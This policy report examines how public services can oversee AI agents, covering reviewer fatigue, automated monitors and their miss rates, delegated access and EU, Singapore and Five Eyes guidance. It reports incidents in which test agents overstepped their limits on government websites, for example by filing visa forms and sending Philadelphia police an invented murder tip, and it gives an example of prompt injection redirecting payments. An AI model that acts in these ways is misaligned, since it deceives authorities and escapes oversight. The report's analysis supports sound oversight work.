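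These caseworkers help people apply but do not decide claims. Government eligibility workers get more training on SNAP, so they might resist more of the wrong suggestions. The experiment also used multiple-choice questions, not case files. However, health workers in India behaved similarly. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) reports that they followed 84.7 per cent of a chatbot's correct answers and 58.7 per cent of its incorrect ones, in situations where the right answer was fairly clear.

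The general finding that people accept many wrong outputs probably carries over, but the percentages do not. The 13.6 per cent from Anthropic's test is about shell commands, so an authority planning its staffing should not use it to predict how people read payslips. It should measure its own reviewers, which it can do fairly cheaply.

### Approving only risky actions

The partners in Singapore's sandbox tied approval to risk, which could save staff a lot of work. Anthropic analysed 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents and classed only 0.8 per cent as irreversible. If the same share applied to the invented office and staff approved only irreversible actions, they would have 240 to approve a day instead of 30,000. At five minutes each, this would take 20 hours of staff time a day.

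The share of irreversible actions would almost certainly be higher in a benefits office, because nearly half of the tool calls came from software work, where programmers can undo most changes. Sending one decision letter per case would alone add up to 1,000 irreversible actions a day. The measured share also relies on a language model's classification of the calls.

People also seem to review larger decisions more carefully. Claude Code's users rejected 39 per cent of the plans it presented, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections were surely matters of taste, as there are many ways to write a program, but they show that the users were reading the plans. A caseworker might give more thought to one page with the proposed decision and its reasons than to thirty requests to open or save something.

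*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working version for scientists. By default, its agents may edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but need approval to write elsewhere. They always need approval before submitting a computing job. This design is sensible, but the paper does not report how many mistakes it stops.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that the freedom developers gave their agents varied much more from person to person than from activity to activity. In an office, this would mean that an applicant's protection depends on which employee handles the case. The team should therefore decide together which actions count as risky and, as with OpenClaw, have software enforce that rule where possible.

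### Samples and planted errors

An office that cannot review every case can review a random sample thoroughly. If the invented office checks 50 of its 1,000 daily cases, the sample will contain two errors on average, and reviewers will miss the other 38. Sampling therefore does little to protect individual applicants, but it lets the office measure the agent's error rate. After 20 working days, the office will have checked 1,000 cases and will know that rate to within about 1.2 percentage points.

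The checks in the sample have to be much better than ordinary review, because reviewers who catch 70 per cent of errors would report an error rate of 2.8 per cent when the true rate is 4 per cent. SNAP's auditors avoid some of this undercounting by interviewing people again and collecting new information, which takes far longer than five minutes.

A targeted sample prevents more errors because reviewers see the most doubtful cases first, but how well this works depends on how well the system identifies those cases. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test of two systems that were almost equally accurate when they worked alone. To reach 76 per cent reliability, one needed people to review 39.2 per cent of its work and the other 29.6 per cent. At 1,000 cases a day, that is a difference of 96 reviews, which a buyer could not have seen from the accuracy figures alone.

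Mitchell and colleagues suggest testing reviewers by planting known errors in the agent's output and counting how many they catch, since sampling cases does not measure the reviewers themselves. Five planted errors a day would give the office 100 in a month, enough to estimate a catch rate of 70 per cent to within about nine points. If the rate falls in the afternoon, the manager can move people to other work or shorten the shift. The office must remove any planted error that reviewers miss before it reaches a real claim.

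Planted errors have a long history in other kinds of inspection, but the case for using them to supervise agents still rests mostly on argument. They are also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues admit. If managers punish staff for missing planted errors, reviewers will learn to look for those and may overlook others.

### Review by a second AI system

The main advantage of a program over a human reviewer with 30,000 prompts is that it does not get tired. In Anthropic's test, an automated check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, and its performance did not change with the length of the session. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands it missed, so adding an ordinary human approver behind the program would have caught about 5 per cent of them.

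In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that the automated check is better than constant prompts, but points out that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands still got through and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety results.

Earlier results were less favourable. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the check missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent exceeded what the user wanted. It usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside stress test in which the check missed 81 per cent of harmful actions across 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. The results depend heavily on how clear the danger is, and mistakes in benefits cases are often unclear.

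The check also wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. At that rate, the invented office would get about 120 false alarms a day, which its staff could manage.

However, this type of check screens for forbidden actions, not factual errors. It receives the user's requests and the agent's proposed actions, but not the documents the agent has read. So it might stop an agent from deleting a case file, but it could not detect that the income on a form differs from the payslip. Anthropic itself advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes.

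A benefits office would need a second system to compare the file with the decision. Chohlas-Wood simulated one for SNAP, using federal audit records from 2022 to 2024. The system flags a possible error, such as a wage that does not match the payslip, and a reviewer checks that point. In the simulation, reviewing the riskiest cases without these flags cost about seven times as much as combining the flags with risk scores.

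Much of this advantage comes from the assumptions. Chohlas-Wood assumed that the system would flag 80 per cent of the errors visible in the documents and that 80 per cent of flags would be right. Checking a flag would take five minutes and correct a real error 80 per cent of the time. An ordinary check of one part of a case, such as earned income, would take ten minutes and work half the time. The cost advantage remained under many changes to these figures, but nobody has yet shown that a real system reaches them.

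In the invented office, the same assumptions would produce 40 flags a day, 32 of them correct. Reviewers would fix about 26 errors in a little over three hours and miss 14. That is almost as good as the six-minute review of every case, but it holds only if every error leaves a trace in the documents. If half of the errors leave no trace, for example because an applicant never mentioned a second job, about 27 would get through.

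SNAP's errors also came from people. An agent and a similar model that checks its work may make the same mistakes, as two reviewers in Nettetal might if they read the same summary. An office could reduce the problem by having the checking model read the original documents before it receives the agent's answer, and by sending a few unflagged cases to a person every day.

Another kind of assistant learns what a particular user tends to allow. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) reports a model that predicted people's data-sharing choices with 94.4 per cent accuracy for high-confidence predictions, and 66.9 per cent where it had no record of the user's earlier choices. Such a model could spare people many prompts about their own data. It would be a poor reviewer of claims because it predicts what someone would approve, not whether approval is right, so a model that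 learned from a clerk who approved everything would approve everything too.

### Clearer previews and easier reversal

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better displays could remedy uninformative prompts, in three studies of a computer-use agent with 12 people each. In the first, participants used an existing display that listed the agent's steps. They found it long and tiring, and missed small errors that changed the result. One participant asked for garlic puffs and fries with a pizza. The agent's log listed three items as added to the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket held only two.

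The researchers then designed a display that showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. Participants found errors faster with it, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest improvement. Even so, an office should test a new screen with planted errors before relying on it, and should not treat the staff's approval of the design as proof that it works.

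Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A tidy list of steps ("opened payslip, read income, filled in form") may reassure a caseworker in the same way, without showing that the answer is right. A picture of the payslip beside the figure on the form would let the caseworker check the figure.

Some errors will get past every reviewer, so offices can also make agents' actions easier to reverse. The evidence for this approach comes mainly from incidents. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) reports that in 54 of 60 incidents, users could intervene only after the harmful action had begun, or not at all. Incident collections leave out the occasions when someone stopped the agent in time, so this is not a rate for agents in general. It does suggest that a stop button is often too late and that an office needs a way to undo the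 agent's actions.

An error can be reversed only if somebody finds it. Only 20 per cent of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* kept logs of their agents' actions or audited them. Without a log, an office that discovers one wrong income figure in June may be unable to find the other households the agent treated the same way in May.

The office can also hold each decision for a day before sending the letter, which would let a clerk withdraw a wrong refusal before the applicant reads it. Applicants would then wait another day for food money, so the office might release approvals at once and hold only refusals and reductions.

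## Agents that reach public services from outside

An authority that never deploys an AI agent will still have to deal with agents that other people use. Anyone can send an agent to a government website, where it can fill in the same forms as a person. The authority has little control over such an agent because it did not choose the model, set its permissions or appoint a supervisor. Someone else also holds the agent's log. In autumn 2026, two AI companies disclosed that some of these agents had come from their own tests.

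### Claude on government websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes several cases in which its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US federal, state and local agencies. The model often worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic left out the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It had notified each agency and briefed the White House.

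A State Department official told Axios that an Anthropic model had submitted 20 applications for non-immigrant visas through the department's public form, one in May and 19 in August (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The department processed none of them, and the official said its systems were never compromised. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model's task was to complete a practice version of the form, and that the applications it sent were incomplete.

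Anthropic rates the real-world impact as minimal and considers the behaviour much less severe than the incidents it reported in July and September, in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The known outcomes support this assessment, but Anthropic's own controls did not prevent them.

OpenAI had made a similar disclosure two weeks earlier. ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026) describes the interactions as unexpected. DiMolfetta's *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (2026) describes them more bluntly and adds that former officials had warned of such intrusions in August. The Irish Times' *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites* (2026) reports that the incidents took place without the company's knowledge, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, conceded that it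 had not disclosed incidents as fast as it would have liked.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

The best-documented case involves PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia Police Department collects tips about open homicide cases. Anthropic had instructed Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages was on this site.

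At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, the model filled in the tip form, writing "I may have information regarding this case," according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). It claimed to remember someone who matched the description, near a street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch. The model had invented all of this. Because it took the street from the page, the tip would have fitted the facts of the case, which might have made it more believable to a detective.

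Anthropic had forbidden the model to sign in to sites, open accounts, buy anything, type in personal data or send anything that could cause damage, but it had not forbidden the model to submit forms. A list of forbidden actions depends on its author foreseeing the possible harms, and whoever wrote this one was apparently thinking of damage to accounts and data, not of a false statement to the police. For a test on random live websites, it would have been safer to block all submissions in software and allow them only on sites that had agreed to take part.

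The tip did no known damage to the investigation. The department's system flagged it as spam, and nobody forwarded it to homicide detectives. Officials did not explain why it went to spam, so it is unclear whether the filter would catch a similar message. According to Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, the department also has procedures for vetting tips, which it treats as potential leads, not facts.

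Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The company told the police nine days later, on 7 October, according to ABC News and CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Landymore gives the date as 8 October, but ABC News and CBS News attribute theirs to the police.

The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable" and demanded stronger safeguards to prevent such incidents from affecting city systems without the city's knowledge. It acknowledged that its own precautions had limited the impact, but objected that an AI system had presented invented information as if it came from a person with knowledge of a homicide, in a case with a real victim and a grieving family. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (Rosenberg, 2026) reported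 that police officials also met representatives of Anthropic. According to Cross, Anthropic has since switched off live internet access in its internal testing while it reviews its security.

In response to Anthropic's disclosure, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, announced that companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair the harm. The task force called this "not optional", but Curi and colleagues point out that it did not specify any penalty or means of enforcement.

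Faster disclosure would have helped only a little in Philadelphia. If Anthropic had called the police on the day it found the tip, they would still have learned of it 72 days late instead of 81, because most of the delay came before anyone at the company noticed. Since a company can't report an incident until it notices one, the receiving service needs its own way to recognise an agent.

### What the police website could have seen

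A web form normally receives the text in its fields, a network address and a description of the browser. None of these reliably shows whether a person or an agent sent the text. An agent using an ordinary browser sends the same description as a person using that browser. The agent's network address may belong to a data centre, but so may the address of a person who uses a privacy service. Puzzles that test whether a visitor is human stop some agents, but they also stop some people with impaired vision.

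An agent can identify itself if its operator wants it to. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, has signed its web requests since 2025. A website can check the cryptographic signature against a key the company publishes, so an impostor can't easily copy it. The signature shows that the visitor is an agent and which company runs it, but not whom the agent is acting for. Signing is voluntary, so a visitor without a signature could still be an agent.

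In Philadelphia, the agent sent the tip as part of a test run by Anthropic, not on behalf of a witness or any other resident. A signature with a contact address would have let the police ask the company about the tip that night, but probably only if someone had checked the spam folder.

Software could close that gap by automatically sending the operator a receipt whenever a declared agent submits a form. Anthropic would then have received a receipt from a police department on 18 July for a tip about a murder. An engineer might still have missed it, but a program that searched for receipts from government addresses would have found it in less than 72 days.

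The police could also require every visitor to prove who they are. That would stop most false tips from agents, but also some true ones, because a witness who is afraid of the killer may not want to give a name. A tip line is probably better off accepting some false tips and vetting what it receives carefully. A benefits office can more easily require proof of identity, since it needs to know who the applicant is anyway.

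### Logins made for people

In Singapore, the government and Google used a sandbox to test agents that operate a browser. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore reports that the partners found today's digital environment, which largely assumes human users, mismatched with one that could reliably support agents at scale. Identity and authentication (how a service establishes who someone is), permissions and access controls may have to change. The agency lists this among the longer-term questions and does not specify in its summary which logins or checks caused trouble in the trial.

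Suppose a man wants an agent to tell the housing-benefit office that his rent has gone up. The simplest way is to give the agent his password. The agent then gets all of his access, just as an agent using a clerk's login gets all of the clerk's, so it could also change the bank account for his payments or close his claim. To withdraw that access, he has to change the password, and even then the agent may stay signed in.

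Extra security checks don't fully solve this. A code sent to the man's phone shows that he was present when the agent logged in, but not when it submitted the form twenty minutes later. The agent can also tick the box marked "I have read this declaration and it is true", so a tick doesn't show that the man read it.

Citizens share their passwords with AI agents because public services lack an interface that outside agents can use. German municipalities had a similar problem internally, where staff copied files between systems that had no interfaces connecting them.

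### How delegated access could work

Under delegated access, the man would give the agent a permission of its own, narrower than his. The process could run as follows.

1. The agent's operator registers it with the office, or with a scheme the office trusts. The agent gets credentials of its own, and the office gets a contact address.
2. The agent requests permission to read the man's current claim and prepare one change of rent. It sends him to the office's own website to decide.
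3. He signs in there, so the agent never handles his password. The website shows the request in plain language, and he agrees to it until midnight tomorrow.
4. The office issues a token, a digital pass that names the man, the agent, the permitted actions and the expiry time.
5. The agent presents the token with every request. The office checks that it is genuine, that this agent is its rightful holder, that it is still valid and that it covers the action.
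6. The agent saves the new rent as a draft. The man checks the figure on the office's website and submits it himself.
7. The office withdraws the permission when he submits the form. He can also withdraw it earlier with one click, without changing his password.

The office logs each action under both identities. In this example, a hidden instruction in an email has also led the agent to try to redirect his payments.

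| Time | Action | For whom | Carried out by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Grant permission | The claimant | The claimant | Valid until midnight tomorrow |
| 10:04 | Read current claim | The claimant | The agent | Allowed |
| 10:05 | Change bank account | The claimant | The agent | Refused, not covered |
| 10:06 | Save new rent as draft | The claimant | The agent | Allowed |
| 10:15 | Submit new rent | The claimant | The claimant | Accepted |
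| 10:15 | Withdraw permission | The claimant | The office | Agent has no further access |

With a shared password, the request at 10:05 would have succeeded, and the log would have recorded it as the claimant's. The refusal protects his money and alerts the office, which can contact the operator and pause the agent until somebody finds the cause.

Withdrawing permission stops only future access. The agent has already read the claim, and the operator may have a copy. Withdrawal can also take effect late. Some services check only that a token is genuine and has not expired, not whether it has been withdrawn, because this is faster, so a withdrawn token works until it expires. An office that uses this method should issue tokens that last a few minutes and renew them as long as the permission stands.

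A valid permission also does not guarantee that the content is correct. If the agent misreads a rent of €700 as €900, every check will still pass, and only the man can catch the mistake, at step 6. The office should therefore show him the old and new rent side by side instead of the whole form.

The design becomes harder when more parties are involved. The man's agent may pass part of the work to another company's agent, and the office needs to know about both. *AI Identity* found no technical standard that covers a delegation from start to finish, which suggests that this problem will not be solved quickly. A daughter may also use her own agent to manage her father's claim. The office would have to record three names in the log, and check that he authorised her before checking that she authorised the agent.

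### What is deployed and what is proposed

For ordinary software, roughly steps 2 to 5 are already covered by OAuth, the standard behind buttons that let one app use an account with another. Governments use it too. HMRC, the UK's tax authority, lets a taxpayer sign in on its website and authorise accounting software to act on particular tax matters. The taxpayer has to renew this authority every 18 months, which suits a bookkeeping program that does the same thing every quarter but would be far too long for an agent that has one change of rent to report.

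Accounting software is also more predictable than an agent. A permission to "manage VAT" is acceptable for a program that files returns in a fixed way, but an agent could do anything the permission covers, including things the taxpayer never considered. Agents therefore need narrower permissions than most services now offer.

Two protocols are widely used to connect agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, gives an agent a standard way to find and call the tools of a database or application. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, from 2025, lets agents from different suppliers describe their abilities and pass tasks to each other. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore names Agent2Agent as an example of the open standards that agents from different organisations will need. Google was a partner in the sandbox, which may explain the choice of example.

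These protocols standardise how agents communicate with other systems, but they don't establish what a citizen has allowed an agent to do. MCP includes optional authorisation rules based on OAuth, but a service still has to define permissions such as "prepare but do not submit". An office could adopt both protocols and still be unable to tell whether the claimant had given the agent any permission.

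Some official data services are already open to agents. The US Census Bureau has published software that lets agents query its statistics through MCP. The US Government Publishing Office has done the same for its collection of federal documents, and India's statistics ministry has done so for its official figures. An agent that uses these services can get a population figure directly from the source instead of guessing how to navigate a website. These are easy cases because the data is public and agents can only read it, so no citizen has to give permission and a mistake changes no record.

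Government work on agent identity is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper for comment on how organisations could apply existing identity standards to AI agents. The paper is not binding and deals mainly with agents inside organisations. Singapore's planned registry will likewise identify only the government's own agents. Ukraine's Diia.AI does not need to identify outside agents, because the state runs both the assistant and the login.

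The components for reading public data are in use, and those for authorising ordinary software have been for years. A narrow permission for an outside company's agent to prepare a benefit claim, with both names recorded in the log, is still mostly at the design stage.

### Do agents increase demand?

Public services are already receiving more interactions and correspondence, as well as longer, more complex submissions, according to PA Consulting's *How can government prepare for agentic flooding?*. The firm attributes this to AI in general and expects agents to accelerate it. It argues that the effort of dealing with government used to limit demand, and that this barrier is now disappearing. The explanation is convincing, although PA Consulting advises governments and so has a commercial reason to warn them.

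The evidence that people use AI to write to authorities is firmer. Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, estimated from word use that language models had helped to produce about 18 per cent of the text in US consumer finance complaints by late 2024. This does not show that people complained more often, since some would have written anyway, only less fluently. The data also predate most agents, and a person presumably still sent each complaint.

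The known incidents don't show how much agents affect public services either. The twenty visa applications came from a test rather than from travellers, and they are a tiny number for a department that handles millions. An office can't measure the effect of agents because it doesn't currently know which submissions come from them.

A rise in applications can mean that more eligible people are getting help, even if a smaller share of applications succeed. Suppose an office receives 1,000 applications a month, of which 600 come from people who qualify, and spends half an hour on each. Agents make applying easier, and the number rises to 1,500, with 800 from people who qualify. Now 200 more households get money they are entitled to, and the office spends 250 extra hours, or an hour and a quarter for each additional household. A manager who looked only at the share of successful applications,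 which falls from 60 to 53 per cent, might miss this benefit and conclude that agents produce junk.

The length of the applications could matter more than their number. If agents also attach long covering letters, so that each case takes 45 minutes, the extra work rises to 625 hours, of which 375 come from longer reading. The office can prevent much of this without turning anyone away by asking for facts in separate fields and limiting the length of free text.

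One person can use an agent to send many complaints. The agent could write to the same council every day about the same hedge, in new words each time, or produce 300 letters that appear to come from 300 neighbours. Staff will misjudge local opinion if they treat these as 300 residents, but they will ignore a real campaign if they assume that all similar letters are fake. Delegated access would let the office count and limit submissions per person, whichever agent sends them, but it would not help services that accept anonymous messages.

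### Blocking agents or letting them in

A service that can't tell a helpful agent from a harmful one has some reason to block them all. Its staff have limited time, and a false statement can hurt somebody before anyone checks it. An agent may also be following a hidden instruction it picked up before reaching the site. Requiring a person to fill in the form at least ensures that someone sees the questions.

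But a block mostly stops agents that identify themselves, such as by signing their requests, while agents that look like ordinary browsers get through. If the service refuses declared agents, operators will have good reason to stop declaring them, and the office will know even less about who is using its forms. Stricter tests to check that visitors are human would catch more agents, but they would also make the site harder to use for people who already find it difficult.

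Those people have the most to gain from agents. As PA Consulting points out, many people struggle to work out what they are entitled to or how to claim it, and many never receive it. Someone who reads slowly, speaks another language or can't see the screen well may be unable to complete a twelve-page form but able to describe their situation to an agent. Others have long had a relative or an accountant to fill in forms for them. If an office accepts forms prepared by an accountant but refuses those prepared by an agent, access to the service depends partly on who can afford help.

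The benefit is still largely unproven. The World Bank's study found that browser agents had more trouble reaching public services than chatbots had describing them, and Singapore's agent put unnecessary personal data into assistance forms. Claimants who can't read a form also can't easily check what an agent wrote in it. An office that lets agents fill in its forms should keep its telephone line and counter, and should not treat a claimant as dishonest because an agent got a figure wrong.

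An office can decide separately for each action whether to allow agents. It has little reason to restrict agents that read public guidance, beyond limiting how fast they load pages. It could let agents prepare applications under a delegated permission and have the citizen submit them. If the citizen can't check the application alone, a staff member could go through the main facts with them by phone.

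The value of a witness statement, however, depends on a person having seen something. An agent may help a witness with spelling or translation, but the police need to be able to speak to the witness. A tip form could therefore state, in text that an agent will also read, that agents may not submit it. The police would still have to vet every tip, because an agent can ignore the notice. But a company that tests its models on live websites could no longer claim that nobody had prohibited agents from submitting the form.

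## What official guidance asks of those who deploy agents

An office decides what its own agents may do, though it can do little about the agents that other people send to its website. Three official texts are relevant to that decision: guidance from six cyber security agencies, Singapore's framework for AI agents, and the EU's AI Act, which is the only one of the three that is law.

Suppose a city in the EU wants to use an AI agent in its housing-benefit office. The agent would read each application with its payslips and tenancy agreement, write to applicants for missing papers, and draft a decision for a caseworker. The city must comply with the Act, and its managers also read the other two texts for practical advice.

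### Six agencies advise starting with low-risk tasks

Six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly wrote the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), which sorts the risks of agents into five groups. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Risk | What can go wrong | In the housing-benefit office |
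|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker uses its identity | An agent that needs one claim can open the whole register |
| Design and configuration | The set-up is insecure, for example because software checks permissions only at start-up | The agent can still open a claim after the office has closed it |
| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, or someone manipulates it | Told to clear the backlog, it drafts refusals for all incomplete applications |
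| Structural | An error spreads between connected agents and tools | One agent misreads the rent, and two others rely on the figure |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell which step caused a result | The log shows a refusal but not the document that led to it |

These risks can combine. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow can then change contracts and approve payments. The log looks normal because the agent makes every change under its own name. The agencies therefore recommend checking identity and permission at each request, and denying agents write access to the logs.

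Under the guidance, organisations should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, this rules out the housing-benefit agent, because every application includes income details.

Other parts of the guidance are less absolute. The agencies also describe controls for high-impact actions and recommend phased deployment, in which an agent gets more access and autonomy over time. In a July notice, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) similarly advises organisations to start with lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's privileges. The restriction to low-risk tasks is probably meant to be temporary. The agencies attribute their caution to immature security practices, evaluation methods and standards. Until these mature, the agencies want organisations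 to expect unexpected behaviour and to prioritise resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency. They do not specify what evidence would show that an organisation can move beyond low-risk tasks.

In the housing office, putting reversibility first could mean holding every result as a draft until a caseworker releases it.

The agencies also suggest looking for a solution that needs no agent, such as dropping a process of little value. If the office asks every applicant for a document that rarely affects the result, it could stop asking, which would help applicants more than having an agent write to them about the document.

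The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need a person's approval. High-impact actions always need approval. A person should review any request to delete logs before it is carried out. When an agent is uncertain, it should stop and refer the case to a person.

### Singapore's framework: limits, accountability, controls and users

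Singapore's framework, which came first, is guidance for any organisation that deploys agents. The minister Josephine Teo announced it in Davos on 22 January, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Version 1.5 followed on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and IMDA updated it again on 5 June. In October, Tan (2026) reported in *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* that the ministry considered existing guidelines applicable to agents while it reviewed its safeguards.

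**Limiting risk in advance** starts with the choice of task. IMDA asks organisations to weigh how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do. Access to sensitive data raises the possible harm but does not rule out using an agent. One of the framework's case studies resembles the housing office. At Bank of Singapore, part of the OCBC group, agents read customers' tax submissions, property documents and dividend statements, then draft a memo on the source of the customers' wealth. The agents start only when a set workflow triggers them, and people check the income documents and the final memo. OCBC supplied the case study, which does not include an error rate.

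IMDA prefers software-enforced limits to written instructions, as it does in its advice on OpenClaw. A caseworker should also not be able to give an agent more access than she has.

**Human accountability** requires an organisation to assign responsibilities internally and in its contracts with suppliers. IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. Approval requests should be short and make the risk clear, and reviewers may have to give written reasons for their decisions on high-risk actions. The organisation should monitor how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. It also needs to measure the agent's errors to interpret these figures.

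**Technical controls** include testing the whole workflow repeatedly, rolling the agent out gradually and reviewing changes to it. IMDA also recommends recording the agent's reasoning at each step. In its account of the Google sandbox, the partners asked why the agent had put surplus personal data in assistance forms. According to the agent's recorded reasoning, it sometimes considered the data relevant and sometimes assumed that it had to include everything it received. A tester could correct that assumption with a clearer instruction. But IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did, so the tester should run the forms again to check whether the instruction worked.

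In another case study, Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company, found that its agent for filling in security questionnaires sometimes gave wrong answers because it relied on expired documents. The company added version numbers and expiry dates to its files so that software passed only current ones to the agent. A housing office has the same problem whenever rent limits change and its older documents go out of date.

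**User responsibility** differs for applicants and staff. Applicants should know that they are dealing with an agent, what it does with their data and which person to contact if it goes wrong. Staff also need training, partly so they can process claims by hand when the agent is unavailable.

### The EU's duty of human oversight

The European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the Act's text as of July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop the system safely. Oversight measures should match the system's risk, autonomy and context of use.

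A provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the organisation that uses it. That organisation must appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, as the compliance guide *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* explains. The Act requires a check by two people only for certain biometric identification systems, so Nettetal's two-person check for housing benefit went beyond Article 14's requirements.

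The legal study *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. For example, a provider's clear warning may make a caseworker aware of the bias, but she will have no time to act on it if her manager allows her only three minutes per claim.

#### Which benefit systems are high-risk

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples to show which systems this covers.

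| What the system does | Classification | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends to a case handler whether to grant unemployment benefit | High-risk | It evaluates eligibility |
| Flags applications for further investigation | High-risk | A flag can delay or prevent payment |
| Answers a case handler's legal questions about one person's claim | High-risk | The answers influence the decision |
| Summarises medical reports that the case handler must also review | Exempt | It performs a narrow procedural task |
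| Translates applications | Exempt | It does not decide eligibility |
| Uses anonymised data to suggest services and pre-fill applications | Outside the category | It supports delivery and does not evaluate eligibility |

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify a system by its intended purpose, which human involvement does not change, so the city's agent would not escape the high-risk category just because a caseworker makes the decision. The way people use a system can help to show that it performs only a procedural or preparatory task, but a provider cannot obtain an exemption simply by adding a reviewer. The German pilots' assurance that a caseworker made every final decision would therefore not settle how the Act classifies their products.

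The draft also covers systems made of several agents. If their linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose, the Commission treats them as one system. An agent that only translates might be exempt on its own, but not as part of a system that assesses claims.

#### Later start dates

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, including access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already in use by then have a grace period, which ends on 2 August 2030 for certain high-risk systems used by public authorities, according to *AI Act update* by FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation.

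If the city introduces its agent in November 2027, it may therefore have until 2030 to comply, provided it does not significantly change the design. If it waits until January 2028, the duties apply from the first day. This gives the city a reason to hurry, although both Singapore and the six agencies advise a gradual start. Changing the agent's model or giving it new powers could count as a significant change and end the extra time.

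### The housing-benefit agent under all three

The table applies the texts to the main steps of the city's plan.

| Step | Six agencies | Singapore | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read applications and payslips | **Discouraged**, because the data is sensitive | **Permitted** with narrow access and suitable controls | **Permitted**, with high-risk duties if the step feeds an eligibility assessment |
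| Ask for a missing payslip | **Approval required** if the impact is high or hard to reverse | **Approval advised**, since a sent message is irreversible | **Permitted**, but the Commission would probably assess it with the rest of the system |
| Draft a decision | **Discouraged** as more than a low-risk task | **Permitted** if a person makes the decision | **Permitted as a high-risk use**, even if a caseworker decides |
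| Send a refusal | **Approval required** | **Approval advised** | **Human oversight required**, but Article 14 does not demand approval of each letter |

The guidance conflicts most over the applicants' data. The six agencies would keep the agent away from this data for now, while Singapore and the EU would let it use the data under conditions. The city could reduce the conflict by limiting what the agent receives. In another IMDA case study, the company Terminal 3 runs a payroll agent that never receives salaries or bank details. Protected software does the calculations and gives the agent only reference numbers and general reasons for a problem.

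The housing office could do the same for missing papers. The agent would receive "claim 482, March payslip missing" and prepare the letter. But ordinary software with a template could write that letter just as well. IMDA points out that a fixed workflow suits some tasks better than an agent.

This solution does not work for drafting decisions, because a useful draft has to explain how the applicant's income affects the claim. The city should probably follow the six agencies' advice at first and test drafting on invented applications. It could then move to a small number of real claims, with one file open at a time and a caseworker reading the original documents. That would go beyond their literal advice, so the city should record why it accepts the risk.

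IMDA and the six agencies both recommend dividing work among separate agents with narrow roles, which is good for security. Under the EU's draft guidelines, however, this does not reduce the city's legal duties, because the agents that read, write and draft would still form one high-risk system.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest requiring several agents to agree on decisions with moderate stakes, and adding human approval only when the stakes are high. The city could use a second agent to check the first, but that would not satisfy Article 14, which requires oversight by people.

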